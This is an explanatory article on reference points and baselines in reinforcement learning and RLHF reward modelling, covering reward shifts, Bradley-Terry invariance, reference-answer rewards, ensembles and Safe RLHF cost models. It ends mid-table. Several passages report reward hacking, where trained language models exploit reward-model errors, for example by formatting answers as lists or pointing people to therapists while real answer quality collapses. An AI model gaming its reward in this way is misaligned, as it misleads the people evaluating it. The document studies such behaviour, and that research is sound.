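# Baselines and zero points in AI alignment methods: when the choice of reference changes what a system does

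## What a zero point is and how to test whether it matters

A zero point, or reference point, is the value, policy or state against which an AI training method measures reward, behaviour or impact. Developers who try to align a system, or make it behave as people intend, nearly always score its behaviour by such a comparison. A score of 7 may count as good because the average is 5. A training method may penalise a chatbot's answer because an earlier version of the chatbot would hardly ever have given it, or penalise a robot because the room looks different from how it would have looked if the robot had done nothing. The average, the earlier chatbot and the undisturbed room are zero points. Moving a zero point sometimes makes no difference to what the system ends up doing, and sometimes determines what it does.

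### Rewards, policies and updates

Reinforcement learning is training by trial and error. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, introduces its parts with a thermostat. The state is the temperature of the room, say 65°F. The action is to turn the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the temperature lies within two degrees of a 70-degree target and 0 otherwise. The policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state; the thermostat starts with a random one, and learning means changing it so as to collect more reward. What training tries to maximise is the return, the sum of the rewards from a given moment onwards:

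$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The best policy is the one with the highest expected return.

Language models fit the same scheme. The prompt is the state, the whole answer is a single action, and the model is the policy, since it assigns a probability to every possible answer. There is one reward, for the complete answer, and developers usually leave out discounting. Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, so in reinforcement learning from human feedback the reward comes from a reward model. This is a network that developers train to give any answer a numerical score, using human or AI judgements, typically choices between two answers to the same prompt.

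The usual way to improve the policy is a policy-gradient update. The model produces an answer $a$ to a prompt $s$, the answer earns a reward $r$, and the training program changes the model's parameters $\theta$ by

$$\Delta\theta = \alpha\,(r - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the current model gives to the answer, and the gradient of its logarithm is the direction to move the parameters to make that answer more likely. The step size $\alpha$ is a small positive number. The program subtracts the advantage baseline $b$ from the reward before the update, so with $b = 0$ it uses the raw reward. The update makes the answer more likely if $r - b$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. If the reward equals the baseline, the answer leaves the parameters unchanged.

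Training is on-policy when the answers come from the current model, and off-policy when they come from an older or different model. Lambert says it is common to take one to four update steps on each batch of answers. From the second step on, training is slightly off-policy because the model has changed since it wrote the answers. Some algorithms correct for this by weighting each answer by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the model that wrote it.

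Several methods also need a measure of how far one policy has moved from another. The standard choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For two probability distributions $P$ and $Q$ over the same answers it is

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q) = \sum_x P(x) \log \frac{P(x)}{Q(x)}$$

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical and positive otherwise. Unlike an ordinary distance, it depends on the order in which they are compared. If $P$ splits its probability 50–50 between two answers and $Q$ splits it 90–10, the divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is about 0.51 and that of $Q$ from $P$ is about 0.37. The divergence of $P$ from $Q$ is infinite if $P$ gives any probability to an answer that $Q$ rules out.

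### Why a shift ought to be harmless

A result from 1944 gives a reason to expect that the zero of a reward scale does not matter. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern showed that anyone whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions chooses as if maximising the expected value of some numerical utility, which can be derived from their choices between gambles. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) gives the example of a person who prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as a holiday destination, and who is indifferent between Bangkok for certain and a lottery with a three-quarters chance of Cardiff and a one-quarter chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam gets utility 0 and Cardiff 1, Bangkok must get 0.75. A scale that gives Amsterdam 1, Bangkok 4 and Cardiff 5 describes the same preferences equally well.

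In general, if $u$ is one such scale, every other has the form $u' = k u + c$ with $k$ positive. The person's preferences don't determine a zero, so Cardiff has no definite amount of utility by itself. Adding $c$ to the utility of every outcome adds $c$ to the expected utility of every gamble, so the ranking of gambles stays the same. Arbital's *Utility function* uses an example in which no ice cream, vanilla and chocolate are worth 0, 5 and 8 euros to someone. Adding 5 to each figure changes none of that person's choices. The figures mean only that the person prefers chocolate to vanilla and vanilla to nothing, and that the step from vanilla to chocolate is 60% as large as the step from nothing to vanilla.

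A reward shift, meaning the same constant added to every reward in some set, can change what a reinforcement learning system does, even though expected return plays the role of expected utility there. The theorem that adding a constant is harmless applies to a constant added once to the value of each complete outcome. When a developer adds a constant at every time step, longer episodes receive it more times. The theorem is also only about which option is best, and a training run has to find that option from a limited number of noisy samples.

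### Testing a zero point

We can test whether a zero point matters by moving it, holding everything else fixed, and checking three things separately: the best policy, the average update, and the actual course of training. The average update is the mean of $\Delta\theta$ over all the answers the current policy might give, weighted by their probability. The course of training is what happens in a real run, where each step uses only a handful of answers and affects which answers come next. A claim that a method "is invariant to reward shifts" is incomplete unless it specifies which of the three stays the same when the zero point moves, because a shift can change one without changing the other two.

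A simple example shows this. A model chooses between answer A, with reward 1, and answer B, with reward 0. A single parameter $\theta$ sets the log-odds of A and starts at zero, so each answer initially has probability one half. The gradient of the chosen answer's log-probability with respect to $\theta$ is +0.5 for A and −0.5 for B. We now add 10 to both rewards and leave the baseline at zero.

| Rewards for A and B | Update after A | Update after B | Average update |
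|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | +0.5α | 0 | +0.25α |
| 11 and 10 | +5.5α | −5α | +0.25α |

Adding 10 to both rewards leaves A better than B by the same margin, so the best policy is the same. The average update is also the same, because a constant of any size contributes nothing on average as long as the samples are on-policy. But the individual updates are very different. When the rewards are 1 and 0, sampling B doesn't change the policy, but when they are 11 and 10, the update strongly reinforces whichever answer the model gives, because both rewards are far above zero.

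With a step size of 0.2 and the original rewards, sampling A once raises its probability from 50% to 52.5%, and sampling B leaves it unchanged. Under the shifted rewards, one sample of A raises it to 75%, and one sample of B lowers it to 27%. After a first B, the model will probably give B again, which lowers the probability of A to 18%. A third B lowers it to 13%. About 30% of runs start with three Bs in a row. A developer could reduce the swings by making the step size much smaller, but the average update would shrink in proportion and training would slow down. Setting the baseline to 10 is better because it turns the rewards of 11 and 10 back into 1 and 0.

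Runs like these can settle permanently on the worse answer. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) studied the same choice in *Beyond variance reduction*, using rewards of 1 and 0 with a baseline of −1, which is arithmetically the same as rewards of 2 and 1 with no baseline. They used the natural policy gradient, a variant that rescales the updates so that rare answers produce larger steps. In 100 runs at each of three increasing step sizes, 5%, 14% and 22% settled on the worse answer. They also proved that, with any fixed negative baseline, the model has a positive probability of giving the worse answer forever. A program that could compute the exact average update would follow the same path whatever the baseline. The failures come from on-policy sampling, where a bad update makes bad samples more likely and those lead to further bad updates. The result does not fully carry over to the plain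 update in the formula above, which they proved converges in the two-answer case, but an early run of unlucky samples still slows learning there.

A reward shift can disturb training in another way when a method learns to predict returns. *Reward Centering* (Naik, Wan and colleagues, 2024) studies continuing tasks, which have no end point, so adding a constant to every reward doesn't change the ranking of policies. Take a loop of three states in which one transition gives a reward of 3 and the other two give 0. With a discount factor of 0.99, the expected returns from the three states are 101.01, 98.99 and 99.99. The useful information is in the differences of one or two points, but the program also has to learn the shared value of about 100 separately for every state. Adding $c$ to each reward raises each expected return by $c/(1-\gamma)$, which at this discount factor is $100c$. Naik and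 colleagues added −8, −4, 0, 4 or 8 to all rewards in a task about admitting jobs to a queue, and Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, behaved very differently in the five versions. Subtracting a running estimate of the average reward, which they call reward centering, nearly eliminated these differences.

In *An Empirical Study of Deep Reinforcement Learning in Continuing Tasks*, Wan, Korenkevych and Zhu (2025) repeated the exercise on a larger scale. They trained four widely used algorithms on 15 tasks with simulated robots, added 100 to every reward, and subtracted it again before comparing results. Performance fell in 59 of the 60 combinations of algorithm and task. In the swimming task, PPO, an algorithm also used to train language models, lost 99% of its lead over random movement, and in several other combinations the trained robot did worse than random.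 Centering the rewards removed the sensitivity to the shift. The size of these effects is probably a poor guide to what would happen with language models, since their training seldom involves discounting over an endless stream of rewards. But the results show that training can go badly wrong even when theory guarantees that the shift leaves the best policy unchanged.

### A number, a policy or a state of the world

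The zero points in these experiments were all numbers. Choosing one seems like choosing between Celsius and Kelvin, which have different zeros but give the same temperature differences. If the choice still changes what the system does, the training procedure is at fault, and a better procedure can in principle remove the effect.

A reference policy is not a choice of units in this way. It is the model from which a training method penalises departures, often a frozen copy of the model as it was before reinforcement learning. In the form that Lambert gives, training then seeks the policy $\pi$ that maximises

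$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. Adding 10 to all rewards adds 10 to this quantity for every policy, and the best policy stays where it was. Replacing the reference policy does move it. In the example with rewards of 1 and 0, let $\beta$ be 1. If the reference policy gives A and B equal probability, the best policy gives A 73% of the time. If the reference policy gives A only 10% of the time, the best policy gives it 23% of the time. No improvement in the training procedure will close that gap, because the two objectives ask for different behaviour.

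The same holds when the reference is a state of the world. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) surveys methods that subtract from the reward a penalty for the difference between the present state and a baseline state, such as the state that would exist if the system had done nothing. Suppose that Lambert's thermostat starts in a room at 65°F that would cool to 55°F with the heater off. Holding the room at 65°F has no impact relative to the starting temperature, but it has an impact of ten degrees relative to what would have happened without the heater. With the second baseline, a thermostat under a heavy enough penalty would let the room go cold.

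## What pairwise comparisons leave undetermined in a reward model

To turn a person's choices between two answers to the same prompt into scores, developers usually use a statistical model that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. Let $r(x,y)$ be the score of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. In the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that people prefer answer $y_1$ to answer $y_0$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_0 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

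The logistic function $\sigma$ turns any number into a probability. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73% and a lead of three points gives 95%. Training adjusts the network to make the average of the following loss as small as possible, where $y^+$ is the answer that the person chose and $y^-$ is the other one:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big)$$

### One free constant for every prompt

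Now add to every score an amount $c(x)$, which may differ between prompts but is the same for all answers to one prompt. The difference between two answers to that prompt becomes

$$[r(x,y_1) + c(x)] - [r(x,y_0) + c(x)] = r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_0)$$

The predicted preferences and the loss depend only on the difference between two answers' scores, so adding the same amount to both scores changes neither. More comparisons of the same kind cannot distinguish the shifted scores from the original ones. The data can show that one answer beats another answer to the same prompt, but not that either is good. A reward model is therefore "not an absolute measurement device", in the words of the textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026).

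The ambiguity is much smaller when people use the Bradley–Terry model to rank competitors, as its inventors did. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, give the example of an online arena where users had compared 130 language models in more than 1.7 million votes. Such votes determine the ratings up to a single constant added to all of them. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), an analysis of a French arena, shifts the ratings to sum to zero, which doesn't affect the comparison between any two models.

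Xing (2026) states in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* that if a chain of comparisons links every item to every other, and some set of scores fits the preferences exactly, those scores are unique up to a single additive constant. The votes in an arena link all the models, so their scores share one constant. Reward model data usually contain no comparisons between answers to different prompts, so each prompt has its own constant.

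A trained network still produces a definite $c(x)$ for each prompt. The value depends on things other than the comparisons, such as the network's random initialization and how it generalizes across prompts. Similar prompts probably get similar constants because the network uses the same parameters for all of them, but the loss doesn't measure whether those constants are right.

### Which uses of the scores depend on the constant

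Suppose reward models M and N fit the same comparisons equally well. Each scores two answers to a question about the capital of Australia and two answers, nine and twelve, to a question about the number of planets in the solar system. Both planet answers are wrong, though nine is closer. N scores each planet answer five points higher than M does.

| Answer | Score from M | Score from N | Either score minus the prompt's mean | M, normalised over all four | N, normalised over all four |
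|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 2 | 2 | +0.5 | +1.26 | −0.45 |
| Canberra, after a long digression | 1 | 1 | −0.5 | +0.63 | −1.34 |
| Nine planets | −1 | 4 | +0.5 | −0.63 | +1.34 |
| Twelve planets | −2 | 3 | −0.5 | −1.26 | +0.45 |

Both models predict that 73% of people will prefer the better answer in each pair. A developer who samples several answers to a prompt and keeps the highest-scoring one gets the same answer from M and N. Only the order within a prompt matters for this purpose, and Sun and colleagues point out that any increasing transformation of the true reward would work as well. Subtracting the prompt's mean score, which some training methods do with a group-mean baseline, also removes the constant. The constant also cancels in the best policy under a KL penalty and in direct preference optimisation, which trains the language model on comparisons without a separate reward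 model, as Im, Danieli and colleagues (2026) note in *Normalized Rewards for Preference Optimization*.

The constant matters when a developer compares scores across prompts. If the developer keeps the top-scoring half of the four answers as training material, those are the two Canberra answers under M and the two wrong planet answers under N. A filter that accepts every score above zero rejects both planet answers under M and accepts all four answers under N. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) identifies the lack of a trustworthy score threshold for accepting an answer as a central limitation of Bradley–Terry reward models.

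Normalising over a whole batch, which means subtracting the mean of all the scores and dividing by their standard deviation, causes a less obvious problem. With N, the correct answer about Canberra scores below zero, so a policy-gradient update makes it less likely, while "twelve planets" becomes more likely. The best policy is still the same. In on-policy training, the average update for each prompt also points in roughly the same direction, for the same reason that adding 10 to both rewards left the average unchanged in the earlier two-answer example. But the individual updates are noisier, and the division can shrink even the average update. If the planet scores were 100 points higher than M's instead of five, the standard deviation would be about 49, and the one-point difference between the two Canberra answers would shrink to 0.02.

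If the reward is transformed nonlinearly, the constant matters even within one prompt. Suppose a developer passes these scores through $\sigma$, to keep them between 0 and 1, and then adds a separate score for harmlessness. The one-point lead of "nine planets" over "twelve planets" becomes 0.15 with M but only 0.03 with N, where the curve is nearly flat. With N, a trivial difference in harmlessness would outweigh it. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024) show in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* that any nonlinear transformation of the reward is sensitive to this constant, which the data do not identify.

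### Setting an average to zero

In an early paper, *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) set the reward model's zero by shifting every score by the same number. They chose this shift and a scaling factor so that answers from the original language model had a mean score of 0 and a variance of 1 across all prompts. They wanted to keep the scale consistent during training, because one version of their method retrained the reward model periodically as new comparisons came in.

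In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. They shifted the finished reward model so that the summaries written by the posters themselves scored 0 on average. A positive score still doesn't show that a summary is better than the human summary of the same post, because the shift moves the scores for all posts by the same amount and leaves the differences between the posts' constants unchanged. If the human summary of a post scores 2, a machine summary that scores 1 is rated worse even though its score is above zero.

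Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, dealt with each prompt separately by adding a penalty during training. With $\eta$ a small positive number, the loss for one comparison becomes

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y^+) - r(x,y^-)\big) + \eta\,\big(r(x,y^+) + r(x,y^-)\big)^2$$

If the two scores are $m + d/2$ and $m - d/2$, where $m$ is their midpoint and $d$ their difference, then the first term of the loss depends only on $d$ and the second equals $4\eta m^2$. The loss is therefore smallest when $m$ is zero, whatever value of $d$ best fits the data. In principle, the penalty fixes the constant without changing any predicted preference.

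Zero now means the midpoint between whichever two answers the dataset happened to contain, which is not very useful. In the example above, the penalty would give "Canberra" and "nine planets" the same score of 0.5, because each is the better of its pair by one point. The penalty makes the scores of different reward models comparable on the same prompt, but it can't make scores reflect the relative quality of answers to different prompts, because the comparisons never contained that information.

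New data could supply the information that comparisons within a single prompt leave out. One option is to ask people whether an answer serves its own prompt better than another answer serves a different prompt. Sun and colleagues argue on theoretical grounds that these cross-prompt comparisons are better for training than single-prompt ones. By Xing's rule, enough of them to link all the prompts would reduce the free constants to one. But this is a strange judgement to ask for, and people may disagree more about whether a good poem beats a good tax calculation than about which of two poems is better. Another option is to label answers one at a time as good or bad, which gives the scale a real zero.

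### Scoring against a reference answer

A developer who wants a nonlinear reward can remove the constant $c(x)$ by subtracting the reward model's score for a reference answer to the same prompt. Both scores include $c(x)$, so it cancels in $r(x,y) - r(x,y_{\mathrm{ref}})$.

Wang and colleagues derive a particular reward of this kind from a definition of success. They count an answer as good if a person would prefer it to the reference answer. Under the Bradley–Terry model this has probability $\sigma(r - r_{\mathrm{ref}})$, where $r_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the score of the reference answer. The aim of training is to reweight the original model's answers by their probability of being good. Under a KL penalty, the best policy multiplies the original probability of each answer by the exponential of its reward, divided by the strength of the penalty. For the two to match, the reward must be the logarithm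 of the probability of being good:

$$u(x,y) = \log \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r_{\mathrm{ref}}(x)\big)$$

Raising the raw score $r$ by one point adds about 0.92 to the transformed score $u$ if the answer starts three points below the reference, 0.38 if it starts level, and 0.03 if it starts three points above. Training on $u$ therefore concentrates on bad answers and gains little from improving answers that are already good. Suppose one answer beats the reference 99% of the time and another beats it 99.9% of the time. With a penalty strength of 1, training on $r$ multiplies the odds of the second answer against the first by 10, while training on $u$ multiplies them by 1.01. A learned reward model probably can't tell the two answers apart reliably, so the smaller factor is more sensible.

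The same reward can also combine several goals. Suppose one answer beats the reference 90% of the time on both helpfulness and harmlessness, while another beats it 45% of the time on helpfulness and 99% on harmlessness. Measured from the reference, the raw scores of each answer add up to the same total. Adding the transformed scores instead is equivalent to multiplying the probabilities, which gives 0.81 for the first answer and 0.45 for the second, a ratio of 1.8. This product estimates the probability that an answer is good in both respects, if judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness are independent given the prompt and answer.

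For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used refusals such as "I can't answer that" as reference answers. Refusals can't serve as a standard for helpfulness, so there they sampled 64 answers per prompt from the starting model and used an estimate of the 85th percentile of the scores as the reference. They then trained a small version of Google's PaLM 2 with KL penalties of various strengths. Two separate evaluator models rated answers from models trained on the transformed reward above those from models trained on the raw reward, at every distance from the starting model. Training on the transformed reward also led to less use of tricks that had earned high raw scores, such as formatting answers as lists or telling people to see a therapist.

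They also tested the two parts of the transformation separately on helpfulness. Subtracting the reference score without applying the log-sigmoid made no difference to performance, which fits the theory, because subtracting a constant for each prompt doesn't change the best policy. Applying the log-sigmoid without the subtraction gave worse results than the raw reward. This amounts to using a reference score of 0 for every prompt, although a score of 0 corresponds to different levels of quality on different prompts.

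Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, use $\sigma(r - r_{\mathrm{ref}})$ without the logarithm, so the reward is the estimated probability of beating the reference answer. They average this over reference answers sampled from the starting model, ten per prompt by default. To compare several rewards, they trained Gemma2-2B, a small open model from Google, with PPO. They measured win rates on the AlpacaEval 2.0 benchmark, adjusted for answer length, with another language model as judge. The starting model scores 50%.

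| Reward used in training | What the score is measured from | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|---|
| Raw score | The reward model's own zero | 0.1% |
| Score divided by running standard deviation | Running mean over all prompts | 0.03% |
| Score rescaled to run from 0 to 1 | Lowest score so far | 67.0% |
| Log-sigmoid, after Wang and colleagues | 85th percentile of reference scores | 47.6% |
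| Sigmoid | Scores of reference answers to the same prompt | 70.8% |

With the raw score, the model learned to exploit errors in the reward model, and its scores kept rising while the quality of its answers collapsed. Subtracting a running mean did not help. A reference answer is not essential, since rescaling the scores to a fixed range did nearly as well (third row). Fu and colleagues give better evidence for subtracting the reference answer's score. They applied S-shaped functions to the scores with and without the subtraction, and the versions with it consistently won more often. Their explanation is that the policy starts as a copy of the model that wrote the reference answers, so the differences start near zero, where the sigmoid is steepest and the model learns fastest. Raw scores may start on a flat part of the curve.

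One reference answer per prompt was enough. The benefit was smaller with GRPO, a training algorithm that already subtracts the mean score of a group of answers to the same prompt. Fu and colleagues attribute the difference to the critic, a network that PPO trains to predict returns and that GRPO does not use. Large rewards make the critic's predictions unstable. With a fourth base model, Qwen3-4B, even the raw score caused no collapse, so the size of the benefit depends a good deal on the model.

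All these methods remove an arbitrary number by subtracting a reference score, but researchers must still choose the reference. When the reward is nonlinear, that choice determines where the reward levels off. When Wang and colleagues combined the two goals, the reference scores acted as weights, because a lower reference for one goal makes its reward level off at a lower score, and training then concentrates on the other goal. For reinforcement learning, they raised the helpfulness reference from the median to the 75th percentile because a weighted sum of raw scores had worked best there with slightly more weight on helpfulness.

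### Ensembles that disagree through their constants

A language model in training will find and exploit the errors of its reward model. Developers can try to limit this by training several reward models and acting cautiously where they disagree, for example by using the lowest score. But the models may disagree only because their constants differ. Suppose three reward models score answers A and B to the same prompt:

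| Reward model | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|
| First | 2 | 1 |
| Second | 1.5 | 0 |
| Third | −1 | 1 |
| Third, with 10 added | 9 | 11 |

The third model's low score for A reflects a real problem with that answer. If we use the lowest of the three scores, A gets −1 and B gets 0, so B wins. Adding 10 to both of the third model's scores changes none of its predicted preferences, but A now gets 1.5 and B still gets 0, so A wins. The third model's scores have become too high to ever be the lowest, so they no longer affect the result. Subtracting the standard deviation from the mean, another cautious rule, also switches from B to A. The plain mean does not switch, because the constant raises both answers' means by the same amount.

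Eisenstein and colleagues introduced their centring penalty for this reason. They pretrained five copies of the language model T5 at each of three sizes, varying only the random seed, then fine-tuned each copy five times per task. This gave 25 reward models for each task and size. The 25 models were almost equally accurate on comparisons like those in their training data, but differed much more on language model answers optimised for a high score. In a summarisation test, the largest reward models were used to pick the best of many candidate summaries. Summaries picked by a single reward model beat the starting model's 85.3% of the time on average. Picking by the mean score of five reward models raised this to 87.3% when the five shared a pretraining run and 90% when they came from separate runs. All these models were trained with the penalty, so the gains reflect real differences in judgement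 rather than arbitrary constants in the scores. The mean usually did about as well as more cautious rules for combining scores, or better.

Later work mostly favours averaging, which avoids the problem of the constants. Fu and colleagues tested a 2024 method that averages the parameters of five reward models into one, which has only one constant per prompt. It reached a win rate of 60.7% on the benchmark in the table above. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, averaging removes its members' independent errors, and training converges to the policy that suits their mean reward. If the members share a bias, the policy converges to that bias. Eisenstein and colleagues had already observed this. About 8% of the answers in their helpfulness data were lists, but after training against an ensemble the share rose to roughly half. A developer who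 still wants to use the lowest score in the ensemble can first subtract each model's score for a common reference answer from its score for the answer being judged. This removes the constants exactly, but not the shared errors.

### When the ambiguity matters

A reward function is partially identifiable if several reward functions would fit even an infinite amount of data equally well. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) works out which changes to the reward leave a given kind of data the same, and which leave the result of a given use the same. The remaining ambiguity is harmless if every change that leaves the data the same also leaves the result the same. A shift by $c(x)$ is therefore harmless when the reward model is used to pick the best of several answers to one prompt, but not when its scores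 are compared with a global threshold.

The test gives only a yes-or-no answer. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, measure how large the loss could be. For each possible decision, they find the worst loss over all rewards that fit the data, then choose the decision whose worst loss is smallest.

For example, suppose all rewards lie between 0 and 1, and for each of two prompts people choose the better answer 55% of the time, which implies a difference in reward of 0.2. Within a prompt, we know this difference exactly, so the worst possible error is zero. Across prompts, each of the two better answers could have any reward from 0.2 to 1. The difference between them could be anything from −0.8 to 0.8, so the safest estimate is zero, which could be wrong by 0.8. Lazzati and Metelli observe that most existing methods pick an arbitrary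 reward from the set consistent with the data and treat it as the true one. A developer who applies the same threshold to raw scores across all prompts does this too.

Comparisons leave more than shifts undetermined. If people's choices reflect a combination of several objectives, such as accuracy, brevity and politeness, comparisons can't recover the separate objectives, according to *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems* (2026). With two objectives, it remains unclear which is which, and with three or more, there are in general infinitely many ways to divide the same choices into objectives.

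Xing shows that even the learned ranking of answers to a single prompt can be wrong if people notice some differences more easily than others. Take answers A, B and C with true rewards of 2, 1 and 0. Suppose people prefer A to B and A to C only 52.5% of the time, because A's advantage is hard to see, but prefer B to C 62% of the time. The majority prefers the better answer in every pair, but a Bradley–Terry model fitted to equal numbers of comparisons for each pair ranks B first, with rewards of about 0.27 for A and 0.33 for B when C's is set to 0. Changing $c(x)$ can't correct this, because it shifts the rewards of A and B by the same amount.

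## Fixing the zero with absolute judgements

An absolute judgement is a verdict on a single answer, such as harmful or harmless, right or wrong. Comparisons between answers to the same prompt determine their scores only up to a constant, which can differ from prompt to prompt. Absolute judgements can fix that constant because they place each answer above or below a threshold meant to be the same for all prompts.

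### Harm labels and the cost model

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, collected both kinds of judgement, following the annotation scheme of an earlier dataset, *BeaverTails* (2023). Crowdworkers first labelled each answer safe or unsafe, where "safe" meant that it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They then ranked pairs of answers to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. Dai and colleagues trained an ordinary reward model on the helpfulness rankings and a second network, the cost model, on the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. The cost model should give more harmful answers higher scores.

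Let $C(x,y)$ be the cost of answer $y$ to prompt $x$. Let $y^h$ be the more harmful answer of a pair and $y^l$ the less harmful one, and let each label $s$ be +1 for a harmful answer and −1 for a harmless one. The loss for the pair is

$$-\log\sigma\big(C(x,y^h)-C(x,y^l)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_h\,C(x,y^h)\big)\;-\;\log\sigma\big(s_l\,C(x,y^l)\big)$$

The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. Adding a constant to both costs leaves it unchanged but changes the other two terms, which use the labels. For example, if a harmful answer has a cost of 3 and a harmless one a cost of −1, the two label terms add up to 0.36. Adding 5 to both costs gives the harmless answer a cost of 4, on the wrong side of zero, and raises the sum of the label terms to 4.02.

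Dai and colleagues treat each label as a comparison with an imagined answer that lies exactly on the boundary between safe and unsafe and has a cost of 0. Labelling an answer with cost $C$ harmful means judging it more harmful than the boundary answer, and the Bradley–Terry model gives that judgement probability $\sigma(C - 0)$. The boundary answer has the same cost for every prompt, so the labels connect prompts that the rankings leave separate.

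If a share $q$ of annotators would call an answer harmful, the label terms by themselves are smallest when its cost is $\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, so a cost of zero would correspond to an even split among annotators. The rankings pull the fitted costs somewhat away from these values, but they add information about degrees of harm that a yes-or-no label lacks. When Dai and colleagues used the output of a plain safety classifier as the cost instead, training reduced harm much less efficiently.

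### How a constraint uses the boundary

Ideally, training would find the most helpful model that never gives an answer with a positive cost. Dai and colleagues considered this too hard to enforce for every possible answer, so they limited the average:

$$\text{maximise } \mathbb{E}[R] \quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}[C] + d \le 0$$

Here $R$ is the helpfulness reward and $d$ is a safety margin that the developer chooses. The training program maximises $R - \lambda C$. It raises the weight $\lambda$ while the average cost plus $d$ is above zero, and lowers it once the model meets the constraint.

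Under this objective, adding a constant to every cost can change the best policy. Suppose a model can refuse (reward 0, cost −3), answer carefully (reward 3, cost −1) or answer recklessly (reward 5, cost 2). With $d = 0$, the best policy is to answer recklessly a third of the time and carefully otherwise, which brings the average cost to zero. If we add 1 to all three costs, the best policy is always to answer carefully. If we subtract 1 instead, the share of reckless answers rises to two thirds. With a fixed weight on cost, neither shift would change the best policy.

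The example also shows a weakness of averaging, because the model satisfies the constraint even though a third of its answers are harmful. The margin $d$ compensates for this, since setting $d = 1$ has the same effect as adding 1 to every cost.

Dai and colleagues trained Alpaca-7B, a small open model, in three rounds. The share of its answers that crowdworkers judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. Human evaluators' ratings of its helpfulness rose by 364 Elo points, which normally corresponds to winning 89% of comparisons. Each round also added training data, including, from the second round on, prompts that researchers had designed to provoke harmful answers, so the improvement can't be due to the boundary alone. A closer test compared the method with seven fixed weights on cost, from 0.01 to 100. With GPT-4 as judge, none of them did as well on helpfulness and harmlessness together.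 In theory, the constrained solution is also optimal under a suitable fixed weight, so the advantage probably comes from finding that weight automatically and adjusting it as the model improves.

Several later methods keep the boundary but change what must stay below it. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) replaces the limit on average cost with a statistical guarantee that the trained model meets the limit with high probability. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs. The paper's own method leaves the model's parameters frozen and trades reward against cost as the model writes its answer.

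The high-confidence method sets its threshold at 0, but it trains its cost model with the Bradley–Terry loss and omits additional terms. If those terms include the harm labels, nothing in the data ties 0 to the boundary between harmful and harmless, so the method's stronger guarantee applies to an arbitrary threshold.

Even with the labels, the learned boundary is imprecise. Dai and colleagues' cost model put 95.6% of test answers on the correct side in the first round but only about 85% in the next two. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) reports that this kind of cost model scored two harmless answers 0.80 and 0.70, classing them as unsafe, and attributes this to the rankings outweighing the labels. Six answers to a prompt yield fifteen comparisons but only six labels. That explanation is doubtful, because the loss above counts each label once for every pair that contains the answer, which makes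 thirty label terms. The rankings also don't force a harmless answer above zero, since two harmless answers can be ranked with costs of −3 and −1. A likelier cause, which the paper also mentions, is that harmless answers may contain alarming words such as "lock picking".

### When annotators draw the line in different places

The crowdworkers in Dai and colleagues' study agreed on safety only 66.5% of the time. Some of this disagreement may come from carelessness, but people also have different standards. Suppose strict annotators would call an explanation of how lock picks work harmful 80% of the time, and lenient ones 20% of the time. With equal numbers of each, half of the labels are "harmful" and the fitted cost is 0. If three quarters of the annotators are strict, 65% of the labels are "harmful" and the cost is 0.62. If three quarters are lenient, the cost is −0.62. Both groups might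 rank every pair of answers identically, in which case the comparisons would not reveal the difference in standards.

A worse problem arises if the two groups label different topics. If strict annotators labeled medical questions and lenient ones labeled computer security questions, zero would mean something different for each topic. This would bring back the free constants, now one for each topic. A limit on the average cost would then let harmless medical answers offset security answers that a strict annotator would reject. A detailed definition of harm, such as the list of 14 categories, leaves less room for such differences. It also gives developers a reason for their choice of zero, which they lack when a network's random initialization sets it.

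### The score for not answering

Factual questions offer another kind of absolute judgement, since an answer is right or wrong whatever other answers the model might have given. Suppose a right answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0 and a wrong answer scores $-w$. A model with probability $p$ of being right expects to score $p - (1-p)w$ by answering. This beats abstaining, or saying "I don't know", if

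$$p > \frac{w}{1+w}$$

| Chance of being right | Expected score, w = 0 | Expected score, w = 1 | Expected score, w = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
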